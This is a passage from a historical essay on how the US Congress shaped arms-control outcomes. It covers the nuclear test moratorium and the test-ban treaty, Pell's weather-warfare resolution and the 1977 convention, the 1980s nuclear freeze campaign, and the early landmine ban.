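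This is the strongest evidence in the nuclear-testing case that Congress changed what the executive did. Bush wanted to keep testing, but the last American test took place on 23 September 1992, days before he signed the law. His successor, Bill Clinton, extended the moratorium and adopted the goal of a treaty by 1996. Congress was not the only influence, since the Cold War was over and Russia and France had already suspended their own tests.

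### A treaty that 44 states must ratify

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. India objected to the draft treaty, partly because it set no timetable for nuclear disarmament, and the talks ended without agreement on 9 August 1996. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which needed only a majority to adopt it and did so on 10 September. *30 years later* (2026), an article from IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, calls this unusual because earlier disarmament treaties had normally been adopted in Geneva first. Clinton signed the treaty two weeks later with the pen Kennedy had used in 1963, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

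Going around the consensus rule did not bring the treaty into force. That requires ratification by 44 named states, which took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. The list ensures that no state with a serious nuclear programme can stay outside while the others are bound, but it also gives each of the 44, including India, a veto.

| Status in 2026 | States on the list of 44 |
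|---|---|
| Ratified (35) | Algeria, Argentina, Australia, Austria, Bangladesh, Belgium, Brazil, Britain, Bulgaria, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Netherlands, Norway, Peru, Poland, Romania, Slovakia, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine, Vietnam |
| Signed but not ratified (5) | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
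| Ratified, then withdrew ratification (1) | Russia |
| Never signed (3) | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

### Why the Senate refused in 1999

The Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, mostly along party lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing*. A week earlier, Biden had told Clinton that all 45 Democrats were ready to vote for it but warned that Republican support was disappearing, Democracy Now! (1999) reported. On the eve of the vote, 62 senators signed a letter asking to postpone it because a formal defeat would embarrass the United States abroad, but the Republican leadership went ahead.

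Clinton mainly argued that the treaty would stop other countries from developing better weapons. The United States had already stopped testing and knew more from past tests than anyone else, so a worldwide ban would hold back its weapons development less than its rivals'. The Arms Control Association reported that present and past chairmen of the Joint Chiefs appeared with him at a White House event for the treaty. Thirty-two Nobel laureates in physics had endorsed it. Unlike the 1963 treaty, this one provided for a worldwide monitoring network and on-site inspections.

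Opponents doubted that the treaty's verification measures would detect very small explosions, or tests muffled by being set off in a large underground cavity. They also worried about the reliability of ageing American warheads. The government planned to check the warheads with computer models and laboratory experiments, but in 1999 nobody could be sure that this would keep working for decades. Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican with a long record of supporting arms control, voted no on both grounds. He also doubted that the treaty could be enforced against a country that broke it.

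The two sides disagreed about detection partly because they applied different standards. Opponents objected that a test could escape notice, which was probably true of the smallest ones, while supporters asked whether tests that small would matter. Rusk had used both standards in 1963. He said that an effective treaty needed enough verification to deter cheating, and that any violation that escaped detection had to be too small to change the military balance substantially. He also wanted the United States to stay ready to resume tests if the Soviet Union abandoned the treaty. The argument about warheads was harder to answer at the time because the evidence would take years to arrive.

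The Senate had helped to halt American tests in 1992, but its membership and majority had changed by the time it refused the ban. Republicans had controlled it since 1995, and of the 32 sponsors from 1973, only Kennedy, Biden and Daniel Inouye of Hawaii were still there. The 1992 clause also differed from the treaty in that it needed only a simple majority, came attached to money that members wanted, and left Congress free to repeal it. A senator could reasonably accept that clause and still refuse a treaty of unlimited duration.

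### The treaty since 1999

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position. The treaty therefore remains at the fourth stage, an agreed text, despite wide support elsewhere. *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle* (Persico, 2026) reports that Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the total to 179, with 188 signatories.

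Testing has nonetheless become rare. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. It is hard to say how much the treaty contributed, because several nuclear powers had stopped testing before it existed. The treaty's monitoring network operates even though the treaty is not in force, and Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs it, says the network can detect even a relatively small weapons test anywhere in the world.

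The dispute over detection is now about explosions smaller than that. The State Department has raised concerns about Russian and Chinese activities since 2019. In late 2025 President Donald Trump accused both countries of testing, which they deny, and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". Russia's deputy foreign minister replied that Moscow would resume tests only if Washington did so first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). Floyd has suggested that the United States, Russia and China ratify together, so that none of them has to go first. U.S. ratification would still take 67 votes if every senator voted, 19 more than the treaty won in 1999.

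## Weather as a weapon: from Senate Resolution 71 to the 1977 convention

On 22 February 1973, two days after Edward Kennedy submitted his resolution on underground tests, Senator Claiborne Pell, a Rhode Island Democrat, submitted one against using the weather, the oceans or earthquakes as weapons of war. It included a complete draft treaty. The Environmental Modification Convention was in force less than six years later. This is the best documented of the eight cases because the State Department has since published the secret memos in which officials argued about how to answer Pell.

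### Rain over the Ho Chi Minh trail

In cloud seeding, an aircraft releases fine particles, often silver iodide, so that the moisture in a cloud gathers on them and falls. The US military tried this over Southeast Asia from 1966 to 1972, first as an experiment and from March 1967 as a regular operation. The target was the Ho Chi Minh trail, the network of roads that carried North Vietnamese troops and supplies south. Rain at the height of the wet season already softened the roads, set off landslides and washed out river crossings, and the planners wanted to prolong these conditions. *Weather Warfare In Southeast Asia*, a 1974 press report, puts the total at 2,602 missions from a base in Thailand and gives the Pentagon's estimate that they raised local rainfall by up to 30 percent. In *Possible International Restraints on Environmental Warfare*, a secret 1974 paper for the National Security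 Council (NSC), Michael Guhin thought the seeding had some effect on the roads but called the results "limited and unquantifiable".

The Pentagon hid this from the Senate. In April 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told the Foreign Relations Committee that American forces had never used weather modification over North Vietnam. Charts from a secret briefing in March 1974, listed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Weather Modification* (1974), show that the operation covered parts of North Vietnam until 1 November 1968. By the time of the briefing, Laird had written to the committee's chairman to correct his testimony.

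Pell held his first hearings in July 1972, on an earlier version of the resolution. Benjamin Forman, a Pentagon lawyer, had explicit instructions not to discuss weather operations in Southeast Asia. Herman Pollack, who ran the State Department's science bureau, opposed the resolution, arguing that the technology was uncertain and a ban would be hard to verify. He had chaired an interagency committee on weather modification, but the Pentagon had refused to tell its members about current operations, even though they all had top-secret clearance.

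### The vote of 11 July 1973

The Senate amended and agreed to Senate Resolution 71 on 11 July 1973, as the official text printed in the record of Pell's 1974 hearing shows. Pell and Guhin both give the vote as 82 to 10. Weather Modification History's *The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) Weather Warfare Ban* reproduces an archive's briefing that incorrectly dates the vote to August 1973.

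The resolution, a non-binding "sense of the Senate", asked the government to seek a treaty with other countries, including all the permanent members of the UN Security Council, along the general lines of Pell's draft. Pell had 18 co-sponsors, including Kennedy, Humphrey and the Republicans Clifford Case and Jacob Javits. The resolution received 82 votes, 15 more than a treaty would need if every senator voted. Because the senators had a draft treaty in front of them, the vote was better evidence of what they would ratify than a vote for limits in general.

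The North Atlantic Assembly, where legislators from NATO countries meet, had recommended a similar treaty in November 1972. Pell later told officials that NATO's member nations had adopted his idea unanimously. That was an exaggeration, since the Assembly's members do not speak for their governments.

### Six months without an answer

Parts of the executive branch were already sympathetic to a ban. In February 1972 the NSC's Under Secretaries Committee, which brought together the agencies' second-ranking officials, reported to President Richard Nixon on weather modification. Most of its members favoured early consideration of a ban unless the military could show that the technique was essential to national security. The Defense Department disagreed, and in May Nixon put off any decision on military use. In July the government renounced hostile climate modification, which nobody knew how to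 carry out, but did not rule out modifying the weather for military purposes.

The Senate's interest made this position harder to maintain. In March 1973 J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, asked the State Department for the administration's view of Pell's text. The department felt it could not reply without reopening the question Nixon had deferred. On 28 June, the day after the committee sent the resolution to the full Senate, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Rush asked Nixon for a review. The White House did not respond, even after the Senate vote two weeks later.

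That autumn Pollack, in *Fulbright Letter—Pell Resolution*, told the new Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, that he doubted whether his own 1972 case to the Senate was still credible. That case did not answer Pell's argument that such weapons should be banned before anyone developed them. It also contradicted the government's own conclusion that physical limits left weather modification with little military value, and it ignored growing concern in Congress and among scientists. Kissinger, who was also Nixon's national security adviser, scribbled an instruction to his deputy to arrange a formal study. He had already told senators at his confirmation hearing that they had to be taken "extremely seriously" on this subject. He repeated the phrase in his reply to Pell, published as *Letter From Secretary of State Kissinger to Senator Pell*, but promised only to look into the matter.

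By January 1974 Pell had lost patience and called another hearing. Pollack testified that the President had very recently ordered a study, while Forman said that, as far as he knew, the Pentagon had received nothing in writing. The order, Kissinger's *Military Aspects of Weather and Other Modification Activities* (1974), is dated 25 January, the day of the hearing. Pollack also said he had no doubt that Pell's interest had influenced the President's decision, and Pell agreed, saying he had harassed Kissinger "publicly, privately, telephonically". Pollack had good reason to flatter the senator questioning him, but his secret memo from the previous autumn also points to Pell's influence.

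Nixon assigned the study to the Defense Department, the agency most opposed to a ban. It was due on 27 March and arrived late. The Department of Defense's *A Study of the Military Aspects of Environmental or Geophysical Modification Activity* gave the military's case little support. It found that the state of the art was "minimal" even for fog and rain, the areas where knowledge was most advanced. The armed forces had two working programmes, both for clearing fog. The Under Secretaries Committee then considered possible limits, and by the summer the agencies had divided into three camps.

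| Agency | Position in 1974 |
|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Preferred no limits, but could accept the Secretary of Defense's version because it would do no serious damage |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Ban only uses with long-term, widespread or especially severe effects |
| State Department and Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | Ban all hostile uses, including rainmaking over enemy roads |

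None of the options included Pell's ban on military research.

### From the Moscow summit to the Senate's consent

The Soviet Union suggested that the communiqué of the July 1974 summit announce talks on the subject, according to Guhin's covering memo to Kissinger. On 3 July Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed to discuss "the most effective measures possible" against the military use of environmental modification. In August, before the talks began, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked the UN General Assembly to consider a broader ban.

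The National Security Council's *Minutes of a Senior Review Group Meeting* records that American officials met on 28 August to decide what they wanted. Kissinger kept asking what the Defense version would prohibit. Robert Ellsworth of the Defense Department answered that it covered events such as earthquakes and tidal waves, most of which the United States could not produce. William Clements, the deputy secretary, was more worried that he could not see why Moscow wanted an agreement. Kissinger guessed that the Soviets had wanted something to sign at the summit, or feared that American technology was ahead. Kissinger considered the practical differences between the two American versions "really quite negligible". He recommended the Defense version to the new President, Gerald Ford, who approved it, according to the State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976*.

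The first talks took place in Moscow from 1 to 5 November 1974. The Soviet position on research was closer to Pell's than the American position was. The Soviet delegation wanted a detailed list of prohibited activities and a ban on research and development, as the U.S. Mission to NATO's *TTBT–PNE Negotiations and EnMod Discussions* (1975) reported to the allies. The Americans refused, arguing that much of the research had both civilian and military uses and that nobody could verify a ban on the military part. They proposed limiting the agreement to techniques that could have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects".

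After two more rounds, the two governments presented identical drafts in August 1975 to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the multilateral negotiating body in Geneva. Other countries won several changes in 1976. At least one delegation still believed that the threshold allowed man-made earthquakes or hurricanes. The American representative, Joseph Martin, denied this in a speech printed in the Department of State Bulletin's *United States Discusses Disarmament Issues in U.N. General Assembly Debate* (1977). He cited an agreed understanding, outside the treaty text, that hostile use of such phenomena would always cross the threshold. On 10 December 1976 the General Assembly voted 96 to 8, with 30 abstentions, to open the convention for signature.

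The United States and 33 other countries signed the convention in Geneva on 18 May 1977, and it entered into force on 5 October 1978 with the twentieth ratification. The US Senate gave its consent by 98 votes to 0 on 28 November 1979, according to Voteview's *96th Congress > Senate > Vote 433* (1979), and the treaty bound the United States from 17 January 1980. The Soviet Union had already ratified it, so the convention reached all six stages, at least for the two countries with the largest programmes. Pell had wanted every permanent member of the Security Council to join, but China did not do so until 2005 and France still has not.

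### Pell's draft and the treaty, clause by clause

| Subject | Pell's draft (1973) | Convention (1977) |
|---|---|---|
| Banned use | Any environmental or geophysical modification as a weapon of war | Military or other hostile use with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, as a means of harming another party |
| Research | Banned if directed at developing such weapons | Not banned |
| Techniques | Weather, climate, earthquakes and oceans, with rain, fog, hail and lightning named | Any deliberate manipulation of natural processes to change the Earth or outer space |
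| Helping others to break the ban | Banned | Banned |
| Checking compliance | No provision | Consultation, an expert committee and complaints to the Security Council |
| Review | Conference after five years | Conference after five years |
| Amendments | Bind every party once a majority ratifies | Bind only the parties that accept them |
| Withdrawal | Allowed with three months' notice | No provision |
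| Entry into force | When the governments holding the treaty documents, including the United States, have ratified | After 20 ratifications |

The convention is wider than Pell's draft in some ways, since it covers outer space and applies to hostile acts outside a declared war. The American and Soviet drafts of 1975 left out the review conference that Pell had proposed, but negotiators in Geneva restored it.

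The threshold matters most. An act needs to meet only one of its three conditions to fall under the ban. The negotiators defined all three in another agreed understanding, and the Federation of American Scientists reproduces the definitions: "widespread" means an area of several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" means a period of months or about a season, and "severe" means serious or significant disruption or harm to people, resources or other assets. A single aircraft seeding a cloud over an enemy road would have violated Pell's draft but probably would not violate the convention.

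It is harder to say whether the convention would have banned the whole operation over the Ho Chi Minh trail. Guhin warned that critics would accuse Washington of banning "everything except the things we know how to do and have done". He clearly thought the Defense version would have allowed the operation. But that version ruled out "continuous and extended" changes to rainfall, and American crews seeded clouds over the region in successive rainy seasons. Under the later definitions, a lawyer could argue that the campaign was widespread and long-lasting even if no single mission was. The treaty has no rule for adding missions together. It also protects only the states that have joined it.

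### The complaint procedure

A party that suspects a violation can ask the UN Secretary-General to convene a Consultative Committee of Experts, and the Secretary-General must do so within a month. Any party may appoint an expert. The committee establishes facts and sends a summary to all the parties, but it cannot impose penalties. Martin called this a "genuine advance over previous practice", because a country without its own specialists could get help with a difficult technical question.

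A party can also complain to the Security Council and submit its evidence. If the Council opens an investigation, every party must cooperate, and if it decides that a violation has harmed a party, the others must provide or support assistance. But these duties apply only if the Council acts, and the United States, the Soviet Union, China, France and Britain could each veto a decision. The states best able to manipulate the weather could therefore block an investigation of themselves.

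The treaty has no inspectors and requires no declarations, so the country making the complaint would have to find most of the evidence itself. Guhin thought outsiders would have little chance of detecting scattered seeding flights, and a better chance with large or repeated operations. The Defense Department saw this as an argument for the threshold, which confined the ban to activities that other states might notice. The argument was reasonable, and it also suited the department, which wanted to keep the option of rainmaking. The Ad Hoc Interagency Group's September 1974 paper, *Illustrative Scenarios for Bilateral U.S.-Soviet Talks on Environmental Warfare*, suggested making the same argument if the Soviets asked about rainmaking, which a few aircraft could carry out unseen.

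### Did the resolution cause the treaty?

When President Jimmy Carter sent the convention to the Senate, he began the treaty's history with Senate Resolution 71 and then moved on to the talks with the Soviet Union (*Convention on the Hostile Use of Environmental Modification Techniques*, Carter, 1978). This is weaker evidence of the resolution's influence than it looks, because Carter was asking for the Senate's consent and had nothing to lose by crediting senators with the idea. He was also describing decisions that two earlier presidents had made.

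The secret records are more convincing because the officials writing them had no audience to please. Nixon had deferred the question in 1972, and the White House ignored the State Department's request to reopen it. The Pentagon study began only after the Senate vote and months of pressure from Pell, and State Department officials wrote privately that they could not answer the Senate without a review. The vote seems to have worked by strengthening officials who already leaned towards a ban, but its effect also depended on Pell, who kept calling hearings in his subcommittee.

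The resolution may instead have succeeded because the weapon had little military value, a reading the same records also support. The Joint Chiefs said the Defense version would do no serious harm to their position, and Guhin thought the case for keeping even hostile rainmaking was "not very strong". If seeding had closed the Ho Chi Minh trail, it is hard to imagine the Pentagon giving way to a non-binding vote, however large.

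Both readings are partly right. The resolution is the best explanation for why Washington studied a ban in early 1974. The Soviet proposal probably explains why the study turned into negotiations so quickly, and it might eventually have forced the Americans to take a position even without Pell's resolution. The military accepted a treaty because the weapon had little value, and the Pentagon's remaining interests explain much of what the treaty left out. Pell failed to get research and small-scale rainmaking banned, the two activities the Defense Department still wanted to be free to pursue.

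## The nuclear freeze campaign: wide support and no freeze treaty

In the early 1980s an American campaign called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It drew far more public support, in crowds and votes, than Pell's resolution on weather weapons had. In May 1983 the House of Representatives endorsed a version of the freeze, but the two governments never negotiated one. Historians still disagree about whether the campaign helped produce the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

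### The proposal

Randall Forsberg, who ran a research institute in Massachusetts, wrote the proposal in a 1980 memorandum, *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, her version would have ended the production of plutonium and uranium for weapons, the assembly of warheads, and all nuclear tests. It would also have stopped the testing, production and deployment of missiles and new aircraft meant mainly to carry nuclear weapons. Each side could have repaired what it had or replaced a worn-out missile with another of the same type, and cuts would have come later.

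Forsberg argued that the two arsenals were roughly equal, so both countries could freeze them without falling behind. She worried more about the next generation of missiles than the existing one. The new missiles would be accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles before launch, which might tempt a frightened government to fire first.

### How many people supported it

In November 1980 voters in western Massachusetts backed a freeze in 59 of 62 towns. Nearly nine in ten of 180 Vermont town meetings did the same in March 1982. That November, freeze measures won 25 of the 28 state and local ballots counted in Lowenthal and Freedman's *Nuclear Freeze* (1982), a briefing for Congress. Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* gives a larger count of ten states and 37 cities and counties, which together had 30 percent of American voters. New Jersey voted 66 percent in favour, according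 to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*. Its question also proposed spending the savings on tax cuts and human services, which may have won some of those votes.

On 12 June 1982 demonstrators filled Central Park in New York. Police estimated more than 750,000 by mid-afternoon, and the Arms Control Association puts the final crowd at a million. The Michigan Daily (1982) reported estimates ranging from 500,000 to a million.

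Pollsters also found large majorities, but the results depended heavily on the question. In April 1982, an AP/NBC poll found 74 percent in favor of a verifiable freeze by both countries and 18 percent against. A New York Times/CBS poll two months later found 72 percent for freezing both arsenals at their present levels. Support fell to 30 percent if a freeze would give the Soviet Union an advantage, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982). Reagan was telling voters that a freeze would give the Soviets that advantage.

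A 1983 Gallup poll asked about a US-Soviet agreement for "an immediate, verifiable freeze" on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Even among evangelical Christians, 60 percent favoured it and 18 percent opposed it. Yet Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* (1983) reported that, in the same poll, 43 percent of the general public approved of Reagan's handling of nuclear arms and 34 percent disapproved. Many people evidently supported the freeze without holding Reagan's opposition to it against him.

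### The votes in Congress

Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield, both sponsors of the 1973 test-ban resolution, introduced a freeze resolution on 10 March 1982. It was looser than Forsberg's memorandum because it asked the United States and the Soviet Union to "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze. Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner offered a rival text that put the freeze after large cuts to equal levels. The rival text had 61 sponsors in the Senate and 103 in the House, according to Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*. Reagan endorsed it on 31 March, so members of Congress could now support both "a freeze" and his weapons programme.

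In June the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 28 to 8 for a text that called for a nuclear freeze followed by arms cuts. On 5 August the full House replaced it with a substitute by William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, that called for cuts before a freeze. The White House had lobbied hard for the substitute. Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590* gives the result as 204 to 202, so one switched vote would have produced a tie and defeated the substitute.

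Freeze supporters claimed their campaign had won them 20 to 30 more House seats in November, though the recession was at least as likely a reason for Democratic gains. They tried again in 1983. Early in the debate, the House refused to exempt Reagan's nuclear build-up from the freeze or to make the freeze optional, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*. But the debate lasted 42 hours over six days, much of it about whether the resolution would bind the President, as Mackay recounts in *The nuclear freeze resolution*. Bob Michel, the Republican leader in the House, compared supporting the resolution to "trying to embrace 50 pounds of jello".

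The House passed the resolution on 4 May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, a total confirmed by Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*. By then it carried a long list of additions:

- Until both countries ratified an agreement, the United States could keep modernising and deploying nuclear weapons.
- The resolution would not hinder NATO's 1979 decision to put new American missiles in Europe.
- A freeze would allow one-for-one replacement of weapons of the same type.
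- Reductions had to follow a freeze within a "reasonable, specified period of time".

Some of these additions changed little, because Forsberg had always allowed replacement and a mutual freeze could not bind the United States until the Soviet Union agreed to it. The last one was more serious. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reports that both sides in the House understood it to mean that the freeze would lapse if the negotiators missed their own deadline for cuts. A government that wanted to resume building could therefore have let the talks on reductions fail. Opponents agreed to a final vote only after this addition passed, by 221 to 203.

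The freeze had less support in the Senate. It failed to win a majority in the Foreign Relations Committee, and on 31 October the full Senate set aside Kennedy's amendment by 58 votes to 40 (Voteview's *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*). A second attempt in October 1984 failed by 55 to 42 (Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 654*). Approving a treaty takes 67 votes when all 100 senators vote, 25 more than the freeze received in 1984.

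### Voting for the freeze and the MX missile

On 24 May 1983, 20 days after it endorsed the freeze, the House voted 239 to 186 to approve money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 123*. Given the two vote totals and the House's 435 seats, at least 82 members must have voted for both measures.

The two votes were less contradictory than they look. The freeze resolution expressly allowed new weapons until a treaty took effect, and a member could argue that the MX would give Moscow a reason to negotiate. The Scowcroft Commission, a panel appointed by Reagan, had also recommended the missile as part of a package that included arms control. After the vote, Reagan thanked members for helping to "reduce the level of nuclear weapons" (Reagan Library, 1983). Members could also please freeze supporters at home without stopping any weapons.

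Votes on funding the MX missile may have given Congress more influence over the negotiations than the freeze vote did. The day after the Senate approved the funds, 18 Republican senators wrote to Reagan that supporting flight tests of the missile did not mean they agreed to deploy 100 of them. They expected him to revise his position on arms control and accept a gradual reduction of both arsenals, according to a press report held by the Reagan Library (2024). By October the American negotiating position included a version of the "build-down", a plan from moderate senators to retire more than one old warhead for each new one. Reagan had a practical reason to listen to them because he still needed their votes for later MX funding.

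In December 1983 the freeze campaign changed its strategy and asked Congress to cut off money for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new missiles, as long as the Soviet Union stopped too. Members could no longer back the campaign and also vote for the MX missile. According to the National Academies, the number of freeze supporters in Congress then fell. Some of the earlier majority had evidently supported the freeze only while they could still vote for weapons like the MX.

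### Why the governments never negotiated a freeze

Reagan's opposition was enough to prevent a freeze treaty. He believed that the Soviet Union was ahead and that a freeze would make its lead permanent and remove its reason to accept cuts. The day after the House vote, he called the resolution "internally inconsistent" and said he could not responsibly support it, according to the Reagan Library (1983). If the Senate had passed it, he would almost certainly have vetoed it. The resolution got 278 votes in the House, seven short of the two thirds needed to override a veto with the same turnout, and even an enacted resolution could not have made him negotiate in good faith. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate in 1984, promised to pursue a freeze, but Reagan won in a landslide.

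A freeze would have been harder to verify than earlier arms treaties because it would have covered factories as well as missile launchers. The SALT agreements of the 1970s had mostly limited launchers because each country could count them from outside the other's territory, using satellites and other "national technical means".

| Activity | Case that parties could check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
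| Deploying missiles | Satellites can see much of the work at launch sites | Some Soviet silos could be reloaded |
| Testing missiles | Outsiders can track full flights | Tests of separate components are easy to hide |
| Producing plutonium and uranium | The plants are large, and intelligence agencies know where they are | Civilian reactors would need inspection |
| Assembling warheads | A complete ban makes any sign of production suspicious | The work is easy to hide, even from intrusive inspectors |
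| Making aircraft and cruise missiles with both nuclear and conventional uses | Parties could allow one-for-one replacement | The two versions can look alike |

Freeze supporters replied that secret production would have to be large to matter. Each side had 20,000 to 30,000 warheads, so 200 hidden ones would have added at most 1 percent. This was a good answer on the military balance, but less useful to a senator who expected the other side to cheat and would have to defend the treaty when it did. The Reagan administration held that no inspections could make a ban on warhead production reliable. Some analysts who had supported SALT worried instead that adequate inspections might be possible but too intrusive for either government to accept, and nobody tested this in negotiations.

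The Soviet Union said it wanted a freeze. In May 1982 its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed freezing the number of long-range weapons as soon as talks on them began. In October 1983 the Soviet Union proposed a comprehensive freeze to the UN General Assembly, which approved it in December by 84 votes to 19, with the United States against. Under the Soviet text, "effective verification" would rely mainly on national technical means, with further cooperation if necessary. Moscow also stood to gain, because a freeze would have stopped the new American missiles in Europe while leaving its own in place. The offer therefore shows that Moscow liked the terms, but it is little evidence of whether Moscow would have admitted inspectors to its weapons factories.

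### Did the campaign help to produce the 1987 treaty?

The strongest evidence for an indirect effect comes from the spring of 1982. Reagan had been in office for over a year without opening talks on long-range weapons, and Lowenthal and Freedman write that freeze supporters tried to fill the gap. Within three weeks of the Kennedy-Hatfield resolution, Reagan called for reductions. He set out terms in May, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks opened on 29 June. In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues that protest helped push American governments, including Reagan's, into arms talks.

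In *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* (2010), the historian Lawrence Wittner makes a broader claim for the movement's influence. He cites Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, who recalled that the White House saw the freeze as a threat to its weapons programme in Congress and possibly to Reagan's re-election. In April 1982 Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Wittner adds that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev credited antiwar organisations with influencing his thinking. McFarlane's account is useful because it explains why the White House would respond. Gorbachev's is weaker evidence, since he had nothing to lose by praising Western peace activists.

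None of this ties the American campaign closely to the 1987 treaty. In November 1981, four months before the freeze reached Congress, Reagan offered to cancel the planned missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Large protests in Western Europe came before that offer and are more likely to have influenced it. Sojourners, a Christian magazine that supports disarmament, credits the wider disarmament movement with starting US-Soviet negotiations, but talks on the European missiles were already under way when Kennedy and Hatfield brought the freeze to Congress.

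Another account credits the 1987 treaty to the deployment of American missiles in Europe, which began in late 1983. An opinion article in Warrior Maven argues that a freeze would have blocked the deployment and so prevented the treaty. The bargaining logic is reasonable, because without those missiles the United States would have had little of the same kind to trade. But Soviet negotiators first responded to the deployment by walking out. They returned in 1985, and in 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand that any deal on these missiles also limit American missile defences. In 1988 he announced large troop cuts without requiring any in return, so he might have given up the Soviet missiles under less pressure.

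Gorbachev's decisions best explain why agreement came in 1987 rather than 1983. Reagan's views also mattered. He privately feared nuclear war and had long said that his build-up was meant to lead to reductions, so he could sign without abandoning his policy. The freeze campaign probably hastened the strategic talks of 1982 and made it politically useful for Reagan to soften his tone. By the time the two leaders signed the treaty, the campaign had lost most of its momentum and merged with another peace group.

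The proposed freeze treaty completed one of the six stages, endorsement by one chamber of Congress. The Soviet government took up the idea, but the American executive never did. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles completed stages two to six. The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5, and it was in force between the two powers from June 1988 until the United States withdrew in 2019. It is less clear that this treaty completed the first stage, because the freeze resolutions had asked both countries to freeze their arsenals, and the treaty required them to destroy a whole class of missiles.

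## Landmines and nuclear weapons: ban treaties made without the great powers

The naval, test-ban and weather treaties all began with governments that had the weapons. In the 1990s a group of mostly small and medium-sized states instead wrote a complete ban on landmines for whoever would sign it, and hoped that the United States, Russia and China would change their conduct later. Another group did the same for nuclear weapons in 2017. Both treaties are in force, and none of the three great powers has joined either.

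When negotiations require consensus, a state that wants to keep a weapon can block or weaken a ban. Supporters of the ban can get around this by moving to a conference of their own or to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide. Most states that rely on the weapon stay away. The rest can then write a strict text, with no exception for wartime and no reservations, the individual opt-outs that many other treaties allow. Some governments and campaigners now want to use this method for autonomous weapons.

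A ban treaty cannot bind states that don't join it, so its supporters rely on stigma. They argue that once most countries treat a weapon as illegitimate, keeping it becomes harder. Allies that have joined the ban cannot help use the weapon, companies and banks avoid business connected to it, and legislators and officers at home start to question whether it is worth keeping. Critics reply that states join a ban when they have little to give up. One test of these views is whether some outsiders change their conduct even to their own disadvantage, as supporters would expect, or members leave once they want the weapon again, as critics would expect.

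### The first laws against landmines

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near, whether that person is a soldier or a child, and it can stay dangerous for decades after a war. Six organisations set up a joint campaign for a ban in October 1992, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). That month the United States adopted a one-year moratorium on exporting these mines. Patrick Leahy, a Democratic senator from Vermont, had sponsored it as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

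Unlike the Borah and Pell resolutions, Leahy's export moratorium was law from the start, and it did not depend on the President negotiating anything. In September 1993 the Senate voted 100 to 0 to extend it for three years. American companies sold few mines abroad by then, which probably helps explain why nobody objected. France announced its own moratorium in 1993, and that December the UN General Assembly asked all states to stop exports. In September 1994 President Bill Clinton told the Assembly that he wanted to eliminate mines eventually. Leahy deserves much of the credit for the early American moves, because he acted before the executive did. But the moratorium left American forces free to use mines.

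In March 1995, Belgium's parliament passed the first national law against making, trading and using antipersonnel mines. Senators Roger Lallemand and Martine Dardenne had initiated the bill. The European Parliament could only pass resolutions. It called for a five-year halt to exports in December 1992 and a ban in June 1995. These resolutions added to the pressure on European governments, but it is hard to show that they changed any government's position.

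### From Geneva to Ottawa

Governments first tried to deal with mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. At a review conference that opened in Vienna in September 1995 and ended in Geneva on 3 May 1996, the members agreed that mines had to be detectable, and that those outside marked and guarded areas had to destroy or deactivate themselves after a time. States could delay complying with some of these rules for nine years. The members did not agree on a ban, although dozens of governments already said they wanted one.

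Canada invited the supporters to Ottawa that October. On the last day, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by asking them to come back by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. This was in effect a negotiating mandate, and no state could veto it because he had not asked for anyone's agreement.

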